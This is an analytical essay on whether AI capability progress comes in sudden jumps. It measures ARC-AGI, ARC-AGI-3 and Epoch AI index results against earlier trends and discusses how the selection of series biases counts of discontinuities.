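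Separating the effect of spending from the effect of new methods is still useful, because the limits on spending are easier to estimate. A secret project that spent $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million would have spent 10,000 times as much, which is about 13 doublings. OpenAI once estimated that the computing power of the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace, even this project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

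The limit is much weaker for a neglected task. If researchers had been spending $100,000 a year on one, a single company could increase that a thousandfold by spending $100 million. A developer may also raise the score by building a better general model and testing it on the benchmark, without working on the task specifically. It is unclear how much of the general model's cost should count as effort on that benchmark.

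### The first ARC-AGI and o3

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a useful case because their organizers recorded prize money, numbers of teams and costs. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first formal ARC contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, and most entrants used this approach for the next three years. Two contests in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each. In 2024 the prize money rose to over $1 million, 1,430 teams took part, and the best score was 53.5 percent. Much of that gain came from test-time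 training, which adjusts a model to each puzzle before it answers.

General language models did far worse. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o reached 5 percent in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. The second run cost about $4,560 a puzzle, while people had done the puzzles for roughly $5 each.

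These costs are estimates and have changed a great deal. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate for the expensive version rose in the spring of 2025 from about $3,000 a puzzle to possibly $30,000. The $4,560 figure dates from December 2025 and uses the price of a related model, o3-pro.

How early o3 was depends on whose earlier results set the trend:

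| Earlier trend | Points per year | o3 at 75.7% | o3 at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models, from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024 | 1.25 | 56 years early | 65 years early |
| Contest winners, from 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024 | 8.4 | 2.5 years early | 4 years early |
| The same, but ending with many 2024 entries combined, at 81% | 15 | no record | 5 months early |

The values are approximate, partly because the contest entries and o3 were tested on different sets of hidden puzzles. The first row leaves out OpenAI's o1, which came between GPT-4o and o3 and scored much higher than GPT-4o.

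A higher score at the start of the trend would have made o3's result look more sudden. ARC Prize says that simply enumerating possible programs could have solved up to 50 percent of the puzzles years earlier. If someone had set that record in 2020, the contest record would have risen by less than a percentage point a year, and o3's cheaper result would have been about 25 years ahead of the trend.

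Measuring progress against effort is inconclusive because the contest's two measures of effort grew at very different rates. Between 2020 and 2024, the prize money rose about fiftyfold, while the number of teams rose by only 57 percent. If the score depends on the logarithm of prize money, o3's 22-point lead over the 2024 winner corresponds to the gain expected from a thirteenfold increase in prizes. If it depends on the logarithm of the number of teams, about a third more teams would have produced the same gain. Neither figure includes what OpenAI spent developing o3.

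The cost of running o3 is a better-defined measure of spending. Using 172 times as much computing raised o3's score by 11.8 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, extra computing would not have closed the gap between GPT-4o and o3, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of it could have given GPT-4 such a score. In what it called speculation, ARC Prize suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves. If so, o3 could be another example of an imported method.

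Targeted preparation may also have helped. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Specialized work can produce high scores on this benchmark. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), Cognizant reports that a model with only 75 million parameters solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles after training from scratch on ARC data. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The cheaper o3 had scored 82.8 percent on the same puzzles. The small model relied on hardware and ideas that entrants in 2020 did not have, so its success does not prove that neglect kept the early scores low.

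### ARC-AGI-3 and its first six months

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. For each completed level, the scoring divides a human baseline number of actions by the player's number and squares the result. A program that completes a level with ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1 percent for it.

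ARC-AGI-3 was not neglected. ARC Prize released it on 25 March 2026 and offered over $2 million in prizes across that year's contests (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that more than a million games were played soon after the launch.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
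| Around 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The ARC-AGI-3 launch announcement gave the best AI score as 0.26 percent, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* report the two highest scores. ARC Prize changed its standard prompt around the time of the June result, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

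If a catalog contained only the scores from March, July and September, the first record it could test would be Astra's, because Opus 5 has only one earlier result to compare against. Before Astra, the record had risen by 29.66 points in 121 days, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, Astra's gain of 32.54 points would have taken 133 days. It took 41, so Astra came about three months early.

Assuming an exponential trend reverses the result. The score had grown sixtyfold between March and July, so at that rate it should have doubled in about three weeks. Astra came roughly three weeks later than this trend predicted.

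With the intermediate results included, most of the surprise falls in July. Measured against the trend from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 was between five months and a year early, depending on when ARC Prize tested Sol. Without Sol's middling result from the weeks before the jump, the previous record would be Opus 4.8's 1.5 percent, and Opus 5 would be about five years early.

Spending on the tests explains little of this progress. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent at a cost of over $10,000. Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000, or about $475 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester before bonuses.

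The harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember, matters much more. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the second harness, for about $19,000. That result would be eight months ahead of the same earlier trend, which is practically the maximum lead possible because a perfect score would be only 0.1 points higher.

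This calculation credits Astra with the effect of the harness, since the earlier scores come from runs without those features. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Many reports still compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did so.

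A new benchmark that strong teams work on immediately has the opposite problem from a neglected one, because its early trend is so steep that even a leap to a perfect score equals only months of progress. It took about five years for any single system to pass 60 percent on the first ARC-AGI and 162 days on ARC-AGI-3, yet converting the jumps into years of progress makes o3's look much more sudden than Astra's. Comparing the time from launch to a fixed score avoids dividing by the early trend, but that time also depends on how difficult each test is and how good AI systems already are when it appears.

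It is also hard to know how much of the steep rise came from work aimed at the test. ARC Prize keeps the scored games secret, makes them different from the public ones and bars specially built harnesses from its official ranking, but it cannot see what developers train on. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 had earlier used the correct number code for ARC colors in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the code. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had learned from a lot of ARC data, by accident or on purpose.

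The 2026 contest may show effort more clearly, because ARC Prize expects the leading entrants to open-source their work. Results are due on 4 December.

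## Counting jumps in large collections of benchmark results

A few well-known benchmarks cannot show how common jumps are. A better count would examine every record in a large collection. Ott and colleagues came closest with their data from Papers With Code, which cover 3,765 vision and language benchmarks across 947 tasks, such as image classification and question answering. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51 percent, had results from three or more dates. AI Impacts' formula needs at least three dates, so it could not find a jump in the rest.

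The collection is also missing some record-setting papers. The researchers picked 20 benchmark datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read 365 of these papers, and 14 reported a new record. That suggests about 290 of the 7,595 papers set records, and Papers With Code had 95 of them, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to a half.

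Missing records make a curve look more abrupt because two small steps merge into one large one. Measuring jumps in years reduces this distortion. If progress is steady, a gain worth two years of progress that arrives after two years matches the trend, even if the record in between is missing.

### Three shapes of record curve

To compare the shapes of record curves, Ott and colleagues kept those with at least five entries over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which report several measures of performance. They scaled all the curves to the same length and height, then sorted them with a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that groups similar patterns.

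| Shape | Curves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% | UCF101, which tests recognition of actions in videos |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS, which tests classification of protein structures |

A curve can have the shape counted in the last row without containing a discontinuity, so that row does not give the share of AI benchmarks with one. Stretching the curves removes their duration, so a burst after one flat year looks the same as a burst after six. A record that doubles every year for ten years makes half of its total gain in the last year. This looks like a late burst on a stretched chart, but each new record arrives when AI Impacts' exponential formula predicts.

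The researchers' model of a burst is also a smooth curve. To illustrate each shape, they looked for the ten record curves closest to an ideal form of it. For the burst, they used −1/x, with x running from −50 to −1. This curve makes only 18 percent of its gain in the first 92 percent of the time and the rest in the last 8 percent. It is a hyperbola, the kind of curve that removed all 17 jumps from the Royal Navy series.

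A burst of progress may also just make up for years when nobody worked on the benchmark, and AI Impacts does not count that as a jump.

The 22 percent can also be too low, because a curve shows a long flat stretch before a burst only if the jump comes late. A record that leaps in the second year of a ten-year series and barely moves afterward looks like early saturation. AlexNet made its jump on ImageNet, the researchers' example of steady growth. That jump came in the contest's third year, and the record kept improving for years, so even a complete ImageNet curve would not have a long flat stretch before a burst.

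### A step as a share of the total gain

For individual records, Ott and colleagues used a measure they call relative improvement:

relative improvement = (new record − last record) ÷ (final record − first result)

Nobody can calculate a step's share of the total gain on the day of a new record, because the final record may still be years away. For example, the last two columns give each step's share in the ImageNet contest, first as calculated in 2012 and then as calculated in 2013.

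| Winner | Error rate | Share of the gain, as of 2012 | Share of the gain, as of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | first result | first result |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 20% | 15% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 16.4% | 80% | 57% |
| Clarifai, 2013 | 11.7% | | 28% |

AlexNet's share of the total error reduction fell from 80 to 57 percent because another team lowered the error rate further the following year. If the error rate reached zero, AlexNet's share would be 33 percent.

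The steps' shares in a series add up to 100 percent, so a series with fewer results has larger steps on average. With three results, the two steps average 50 percent each, and with eleven results, the average is 10 percent. This complicates the study's interpretation of its map of language benchmarks, which shows modest improvements until 2018 and a slight cluster of large ones in 2018 and 2019. The researchers suggested that language systems had improved sharply while the benchmarks still left room for improvement. But many new language benchmarks were also introduced in those two years, and benchmarks with short histories would produce large shares anyway. The map also shows only the largest improvement for each task and month, which makes bursts more prominent.

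The measure is still useful because it can be converted into years of progress at the earlier rate. The gain under test and the earlier rate are both divided by the same total, so the total cancels out when they are compared. AlexNet's share is 3.9 times the share of the step before it, in either column. That step took one year, so AlexNet's gain equals 3.9 years of progress. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves 2.9 years, the same result as from the raw error rates.

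Anyone with the dates could make this conversion for every benchmark with at least three records. Ott and colleagues have published their data and code, but nobody seems to have done it. It would take some care. For 87 of the performance measures in the collection, higher scores counted as better on some benchmarks and worse on others, and the researchers had to resolve these conflicts by hand. Someone would also have to judge which of the resulting jumps are robust.

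### What Ott and colleagues found about causes

The researchers did not assign a cause to any of the 241 bursts. They thought that unpredictable progress probably reflects both the limitations of benchmarking and real, sudden advances in ability. They gave three possible reasons for a flat stretch: a lack of technical progress, a lack of interest in the benchmark, or a ceiling on its scores. A later burst looks like a breakthrough only if the flat stretch came from a lack of technical progress. If it came from a lack of interest, the burst may show only that someone finally made an effort.

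They also raised the possibility of imported methods, which they called cross-pollination. They argued that deep learning models are flexible enough for developments to move between very different tasks. Researchers used convolutional networks from computer vision to classify text when vision was advancing quickly, and others later adapted the transformer for images when language processing was advancing quickly.

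Both examples show that methods moved between the two fields, but the study doesn't connect either example to a jump in a particular record. Someone could look up the system behind each of the 241 bursts and where its main technique had worked before. The same check on a sample of the steady curves would be just as important, because a high share of imported methods among the bursts would mean little if most records on the steady curves also followed one.

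### One scale for many benchmarks

The researchers used data exported in July 2022, so the study covers none of the language models released since. A newer study would face a different problem. The best models now often approach a perfect score within a year or two of a benchmark's release, which leaves little data for estimating the rate of progress before a jump.

Epoch AI's answer is to combine benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each model has a single number for its capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

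score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Scores follow the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. The slope differs between benchmarks because some go from very hard to very easy over a narrower range of capability than others.

The capability of record-setting models has grown by about 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model that starts at 50 percent and improves at this rate would score 75, 90 and 96 percent in the next three years. The yearly gains shrink from 25 points to 15 and then 6, although capability grows at a constant rate. The formula therefore corrects for the ceiling on scores, and harder benchmarks are used to measure progress once the easier ones are saturated.

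The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is fewer than one in five of the possible combinations of model and benchmark, so many pairs of models never took the same test. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because so few scores would link them only weakly to the other models. The units are arbitrary. The paper sets the difficulty of one common-sense test, WinoGrande, to zero, while the Epoch Capabilities Index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The choice of units doesn't affect a jump measured in years, because the gain is divided by an earlier rate in the same units.

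The shape of the curve could affect the number of jumps counted. The researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it predicted scores about as well as the S-curve. But when scores are near 0 or 100 percent, as new records often are, the same gain in score means a different gain in capability under each formula.

The index also averages over abilities, so if a model leaps ahead on one benchmark and does as expected on ten others, its overall score rises only slightly. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering test and worse on one that involves recognizing places in pictures. The index is therefore poor for finding narrow jumps, which AI Impacts expected to be more common, and better for finding jumps in many abilities at once.

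Developers may raise some scores by preparing for particular tests, but this does not seem to distort the scale much. The researchers compared benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with those on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

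### A test for accelerations

The paper also tests for accelerations. It fits two straight lines to the record-setting models, chooses the best-fitting break date, and reports an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first.

To see how well this works, the researchers simulated data in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling within two or three months if all models sped up. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long.

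The test also raised many false alarms. On synthetic data with no acceleration, it reported one 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the test caught every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6, raising a 10 percent probability to about 23 percent. The researchers recommend treating a positive result as a reason to look closer, not as proof.

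On real data, the best break fell in April 2024. The rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which narrowly missed the test's threshold. With sparser data from before 2023 included, the factor was about 1.7. The simulated data contained changes of slope but no jumps, so the simulations don't show how the test would handle a record that jumps once and then improves at the old rate.

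### How early o1-preview was

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. In the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, o1-preview has 135.77 points. The previous record was 130.00, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 84 days earlier.

If the trend starts with GPT-4, which scored 126.19 points in March 2023, the record rose by 3.0 points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that rate, o1-preview's gain of 5.77 points would have taken 1.9 years. o1-preview came out 84 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gain was 1.7 years early.

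If the trend starts in February 2024 instead, with Claude 3 Opus at 126.51, the earlier rate is 11.4 points a year and o1-preview is only about three months early. The two answers differ so much because the longer trend includes about a year of almost no progress that the shorter one leaves out. GPT-4 led the index during that time, by far the longest lead of any model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by a third of a point.

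| Trend | Points per year | o1-preview early by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 3 months |
| Line through record models without reasoning, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 6 months |
| GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, in an older edition of the scores | 5.4 | 3 months |

The third row compares o1-preview with Epoch AI's fitted line for models without reasoning, which was at 132.6 points that week. The line includes models released after o1-preview, so nobody could have drawn it at the time. Its advantage is that it uses models other developers were making in the same months.

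The last row comes from the scores behind Epoch AI's first analysis of the acceleration, which ended in December 2025. In that edition, Gemini 1.5 Pro already held the record in May 2024 with 132.32 points, so o1-preview gained much less. The newer edition lists Gemini 1.5 Pro twice, with 127.17 points in May and 132.69 in September. The older edition probably gave the May release the September version's score. If so, one misdated entry shrank the jump from 1.7 years to three months.

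The record technically belongs to o1-mini, which scored 136.64 on the same day. That score was 2.0 years ahead of the trend since GPT-4 and about four months ahead of the trend since Claude 3 Opus.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1 points. At the low end, o1-preview was about seven months ahead of the longer trend. At the high end, GPT-4 would have been as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there would be no earlier progress to compare o1-preview with.

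The jump disappears when measured against a still longer trend. In the older edition, GPT-3.5 had 118.62 points in March 2022 and GPT-4 had 125.80 a year later, a rise of 7.2 points. If the record had kept rising at that pace after GPT-4, it would have reached 136.6 by September 2024, slightly above o1-preview's score in that edition. On this view, progress stalled after GPT-4, and o1-preview brought the record back close to its earlier trend. GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, so this is a weak basis for a trend, but no weaker than using the four months between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

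METR's series has no jump here either. Based on the task lengths that accompany the older scores, o1-preview arrived about three weeks later than expected from the trend between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Whether reasoning models borrowed their method

Of the changes that came with reasoning models, reinforcement learning has the clearest history in another field, because DeepMind had used it to train AlphaGo.

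This can reasonably be called an import from games, where reinforcement learning worked well partly because a program can tell automatically who won. Programs can also check answers in mathematics and run code. Epoch AI points out in its April 2026 report that this makes mathematics and programming natural targets for reinforcement learning, and most of the evidence for faster progress comes from these two areas.

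Under a loose definition, o1-preview counts as a jump that followed an imported method, but under a strict one it probably doesn't, because language models already used reinforcement learning. Epoch AI describes the change as heavier use of the method, not its first use. If developers had imported it years earlier and then applied much more of it to a new kind of problem, the import and the jump were separate events. Written reasoning also has no obvious counterpart in Go programs.

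It is easier to study whether reasoning training caused the gain, because some developers released similar models with and without it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1, built on the same pretrained model, less than four weeks later. By Epoch AI's estimates, the extra training raised the total computing power used by about 18 percent. V3 has 133.1 points and R1 has 139.7, a difference that would have taken a year at the rate models without reasoning were improving.

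This comparison is close to an ablation, but R1 also writes far more before it answers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training from that of the extra computation during use. Adding reasoning evidently did not guarantee a large gain, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only about one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash released the month before. Both Gemini scores are uncertain by several points.

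### A jump or a change of slope in 2024

The record kept rising quickly after o1-preview. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for the others rises by 6. The faster trend has lasted at least from September 2024 to June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points, half a point above the line for reasoning models.

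In September 2024, the line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the older line. By June 2026, it was about 18 points above where the older line would have been if it had continued. That initial jump accounts for about a quarter of the 18-point difference, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. This is the main reason to describe 2024 as a change of slope, with or without a modest jump at the beginning.

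The date when the slope changed is less clear. Epoch AI's first analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models appeared. Its 90 percent interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before then. Taken literally, these estimates imply that something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

The fitting method is another possible explanation. Because the two lines had to meet, the second could reach the reasoning models' high scores only by starting earlier. Epoch AI's two newer lines, if extended backward, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the jump between them. A jump in September followed by faster progress could therefore produce an estimated break in the spring even if nothing changed then. The doubtful Gemini 1.5 Pro score, dated six weeks after the estimated break, would also have pulled the estimate earlier.

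However, progress in models without reasoning may also have sped up in early 2024. Their record rose from 126.5 points with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a year later. That is about 11 points a year, nearly as fast as the reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates 6 points a year for models without reasoning because its trend line starts with GPT-4 and includes the following year, when the record barely rose. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, the faster trend may have begun before o1-preview, and reasoning models may have mostly continued it.

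The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong but not overwhelming. In the first analysis, two lines fit better than one in about 80 percent of resampled datasets, judged by the Bayesian information criterion. The second slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the first. The later report tested whether more frequent releases could create a false acceleration, since a record that many developers update every few weeks can seem to rise faster. It filled in daily values between records to remove this effect, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

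The acceleration may not extend to all abilities. Of the four measures in that report, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts per problem to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained them for these conditions. But the series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

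The faster rate may also depend on spending that cannot grow at the same pace for long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning at their current rate for only one or two more years. A slowdown after that would make the period since 2024 look more like a long, gradual jump than a permanent change of slope. The records up to June 2026 show no sign of a slowdown.

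## How the choice of series biases the counts

Every count of jumps depends on which series the researchers examined. Researchers who search for abrupt changes will find more of them than a typical series contains. Requiring long, complete records introduces a different bias, because it leaves out jumps in fields that nobody measured.

### How a series entered the AI Impacts catalog

Besides its paid call for examples, AI Impacts asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. By the end of 2019, the team had not examined, or had only partly examined, about fifty of its roughly ninety suggestions. The researchers also looked for metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily available data. They followed no formal procedure because they wanted to learn how easy it is to find large discontinuities and where they tend to arise. They expected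 the set to be "heavily skewed" toward large discontinuities.

Some of their steps pushed the count down, however.

| Step | Likely effect on the count |
|---|---|
| People suggested changes that looked abrupt | Raises it |
| Researchers chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump | Raises it |
| They often followed several related metrics for one technology | Raises the number of jumps, but not of events |
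| They left out contrived metrics and near copies of series with known jumps | Lowers it |
| They needed two earlier records before they could test a new one | Lowers it |
| They covered only part of some histories | Lowers it |
| They set cases aside when they could not find data | Unknown |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large robust jump. If each of the 50 unfinished suggestions added one more trend, the share could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of them had such a jump, to 70 percent, if all of them did.

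AI Impacts calls its rates a loose upper bound for similar technologies, which assumes that the steps that raise the count outweigh those that lower it. That is probably true, but people were not very good at spotting jumps. Grace reported that suggested discontinuities often turned out not to be real, and that the team found many others without specifically looking for them. For example, Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin was 10 to 25 years early, while two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look more than a thousand years early, although gaps in the data could explain that.

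Researchers can also leave out a series because it contains no jump. Nuño Sempere, who studied discontinuities independently of AI Impacts, found jumps in the length of ships and the time needed to travel around the world, and wrote up both series in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He also looked at yacht races and at Atlantic crossing times from 1833 to 1952, but saw no discontinuities and decided not to research them further. A catalog of only the series he wrote up would show jumps in two out of two, instead of two out of four. Sempere warned that the ship *Great Eastern* was a poor basis for estimating a general rate of discontinuities, because someone had brought it to his attention precisely for being surprising.

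### Sempere's fifty technologies

To get a better estimate, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which its editors had presumably compiled without discontinuities in mind. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether it had ever made a sudden leap. He concluded that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the plausible leaps as big, or 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

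AI Impacts' 32 percent refers to large, robust jumps, a stricter standard than Sempere used for his 12 cases. He assumed that a third of them would meet it after closer study, which leaves four technologies, or 8 percent. He thought the "robust" requirement excluded too much, since a real jump can fail it for lack of good data. His example was the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press.

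Sempere did not measure the proportion of one third, so a critic compared Sempere's list with that of AI Impacts. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies and found discontinuities in three, all of them large and robust. Excluding one doubtful case makes the proportion three out of seven, which would leave about five of the 12 big leaps. Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to distinguish this proportion from one third.

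The same critic pointed out that a broad category such as robotics contains many series and so has more chances to include a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere then split his list into 21 broad and 29 narrower technologies and found big leaps in 24 percent of each group.

Another critic went through the 12 big leaps and accepted only a few of them as relevant to AI:

- Printing counted, aluminium probably did, and rockets seemed to, although the critic wanted to see numbers.
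- Aviation, spaceflight, nuclear technology and a method for copying DNA were the beginnings of something new, so they had no earlier trend.
- Petroleum use may have risen abruptly, but that shows how fast people adopted a product, not how much better it was.
- Car production sped up under Henry Ford when few people had yet tried to build cars quickly.
- The type of transistor that Sempere had in mind was slower and less reliable than its rivals at first.
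- Radar and radio looked like fast progress from heavy effort or frequent inventions.

AI Impacts also distinguishes the start of a new trend from a jump in an existing one, but the classification depends on the metric. Nuclear energy had no earlier trend, but explosive power per unit of weight had been rising for about a thousand years, so nuclear weapons are among AI Impacts' ten large robust events.

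Sempere acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might have led him to see too many, and suggested pooling several people's judgments. His list may also overrepresent technologies that made sudden leaps. A technology usually gets its own history article because it became important, and a sudden leap may be one reason it did.

### Correcting for selection

Researchers could correct for having favored series with jumps if they knew how strongly they had favored them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 series contain a jump, and a catalog includes half of those 100 but only a tenth of the other 900. A series with a jump is then five times as likely to be included. The catalog has 50 series with jumps and 90 without, so about 36 percent of its series contain a jump, compared with 10 percent of all 1,000.

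To recover the true rate, divide the number of jumpy series by five. That leaves 10 jumpy series for every 90 smooth ones, or 10 percent. In general,

true share = q ÷ (q + k × (1 − q))

where q is the share of jumpy series in the catalog and k is how many times as likely a jumpy series was to enter it.

The formula also works for the share of jumps that followed an imported method. Here k is how many times as likely a jump was to make the list if its method came from another field. The table applies the formula to AI Impacts' count of 12 out of 38 trends and to the earlier comparison of seven AI jumps, five of which followed an import if "import" is defined loosely.

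| k | Trends with a large robust jump | Jumps that followed an imported method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 32% | 71% |
| 2 | 19% | 56% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 4% | 20% |

With k at five, AI Impacts' rate falls to 8 percent, the same as Sempere's estimate. This agreement is weak support for either figure, because Sempere's estimate depends on an assumed proportion and counts whole technologies rather than single series. Because of chance alone, the corrected rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent, even if the 38 trends were independent, which they are not.

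Nobody knows the real value of k for any of these catalogs. It probably varies with the size of the jump, since people are more likely to notice and suggest a large jump than a small one. Applying the same correction to jumps of every size would then remove too little from the count of large jumps and too much from the count of small ones.

### Missing trends and saturated benchmarks

People can find a jump in a field only if its performance has been measured repeatedly over time. Constantin could not judge arcade games because they lacked such measurements. Missing data may also help explain why most of the discontinuities AI Impacts found date from after 1800. Grace noted that recent records are much more plentiful and that the team did not call something a discontinuity without enough data to be confident.

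A benchmark can also stop registering progress. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score that the test seems to allow. Their index is

saturation = e^(−R²), with R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

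A saturation index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 0.9 or more as very high. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth-best scores 90 percent. The researchers replace the number of questions with its square root, here 100, to keep huge tests from dominating the results. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is then about 4 points. Dividing the 2-point gap by this error gives an R of 0.49 and an index of 0.78, which counts as high. If the fifth-best model scored 82 percent, the index would be 0.01.

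By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. That result depends heavily on the square root. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error in the example is 0.4 points and the index is nearly zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used full test sizes for their own data, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although their order changed little. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough description of how crowded the leaderboards are.

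The index can also be high when scores are low. Five models stuck at around 20 percent get a high value, even though scores could still jump. Akhtar and colleagues expected that a new type of model could make such a benchmark useful again. If developers stop using the benchmark before that happens, its record will not include the jump.

The study does not measure how often people abandon benchmarks. The researchers required a reasonably current leaderboard, and a benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. These rules excluded many benchmarks that people had already dropped, including BIG-bench, which lacked suitable leaderboard data. Of the benchmarks in the sample, 43 percent of those released in the past two years were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. The difference could be due to chance, but it may understate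 the effect of age, because the sample was less likely to include old benchmarks that nobody uses anymore.

If one program solves a benchmark in a single leap, nobody has much reason to keep its leaderboard current. A catalog of jumps that includes only active benchmarks would then leave out that series because of the jump.

### Whether researchers smooth their own records

Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that research teams make record curves smoother than progress in the underlying ideas. A team with a new method tunes it and adds other techniques until the result beats the record. It can then publish, so it has little reason to continue. The next team starts from there, so the benefit of one large idea spreads over several small records.

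Greenblatt's example is batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network in a stable range during training. He considers it a large advance because removing it would greatly harm current image-recognition models, even after retuning. Yet in the paper that introduced it, batch normalization lowered the best ImageNet error rate only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent.

Such a small gain has other possible explanations. Some ImageNet photographs have wrong labels, so an error rate below 5 percent may not have had much further to fall. Also, removing the technique from a current model shows how much that model depends on it now. This can be far more than the technique added at first, because researchers have since built other components around it.

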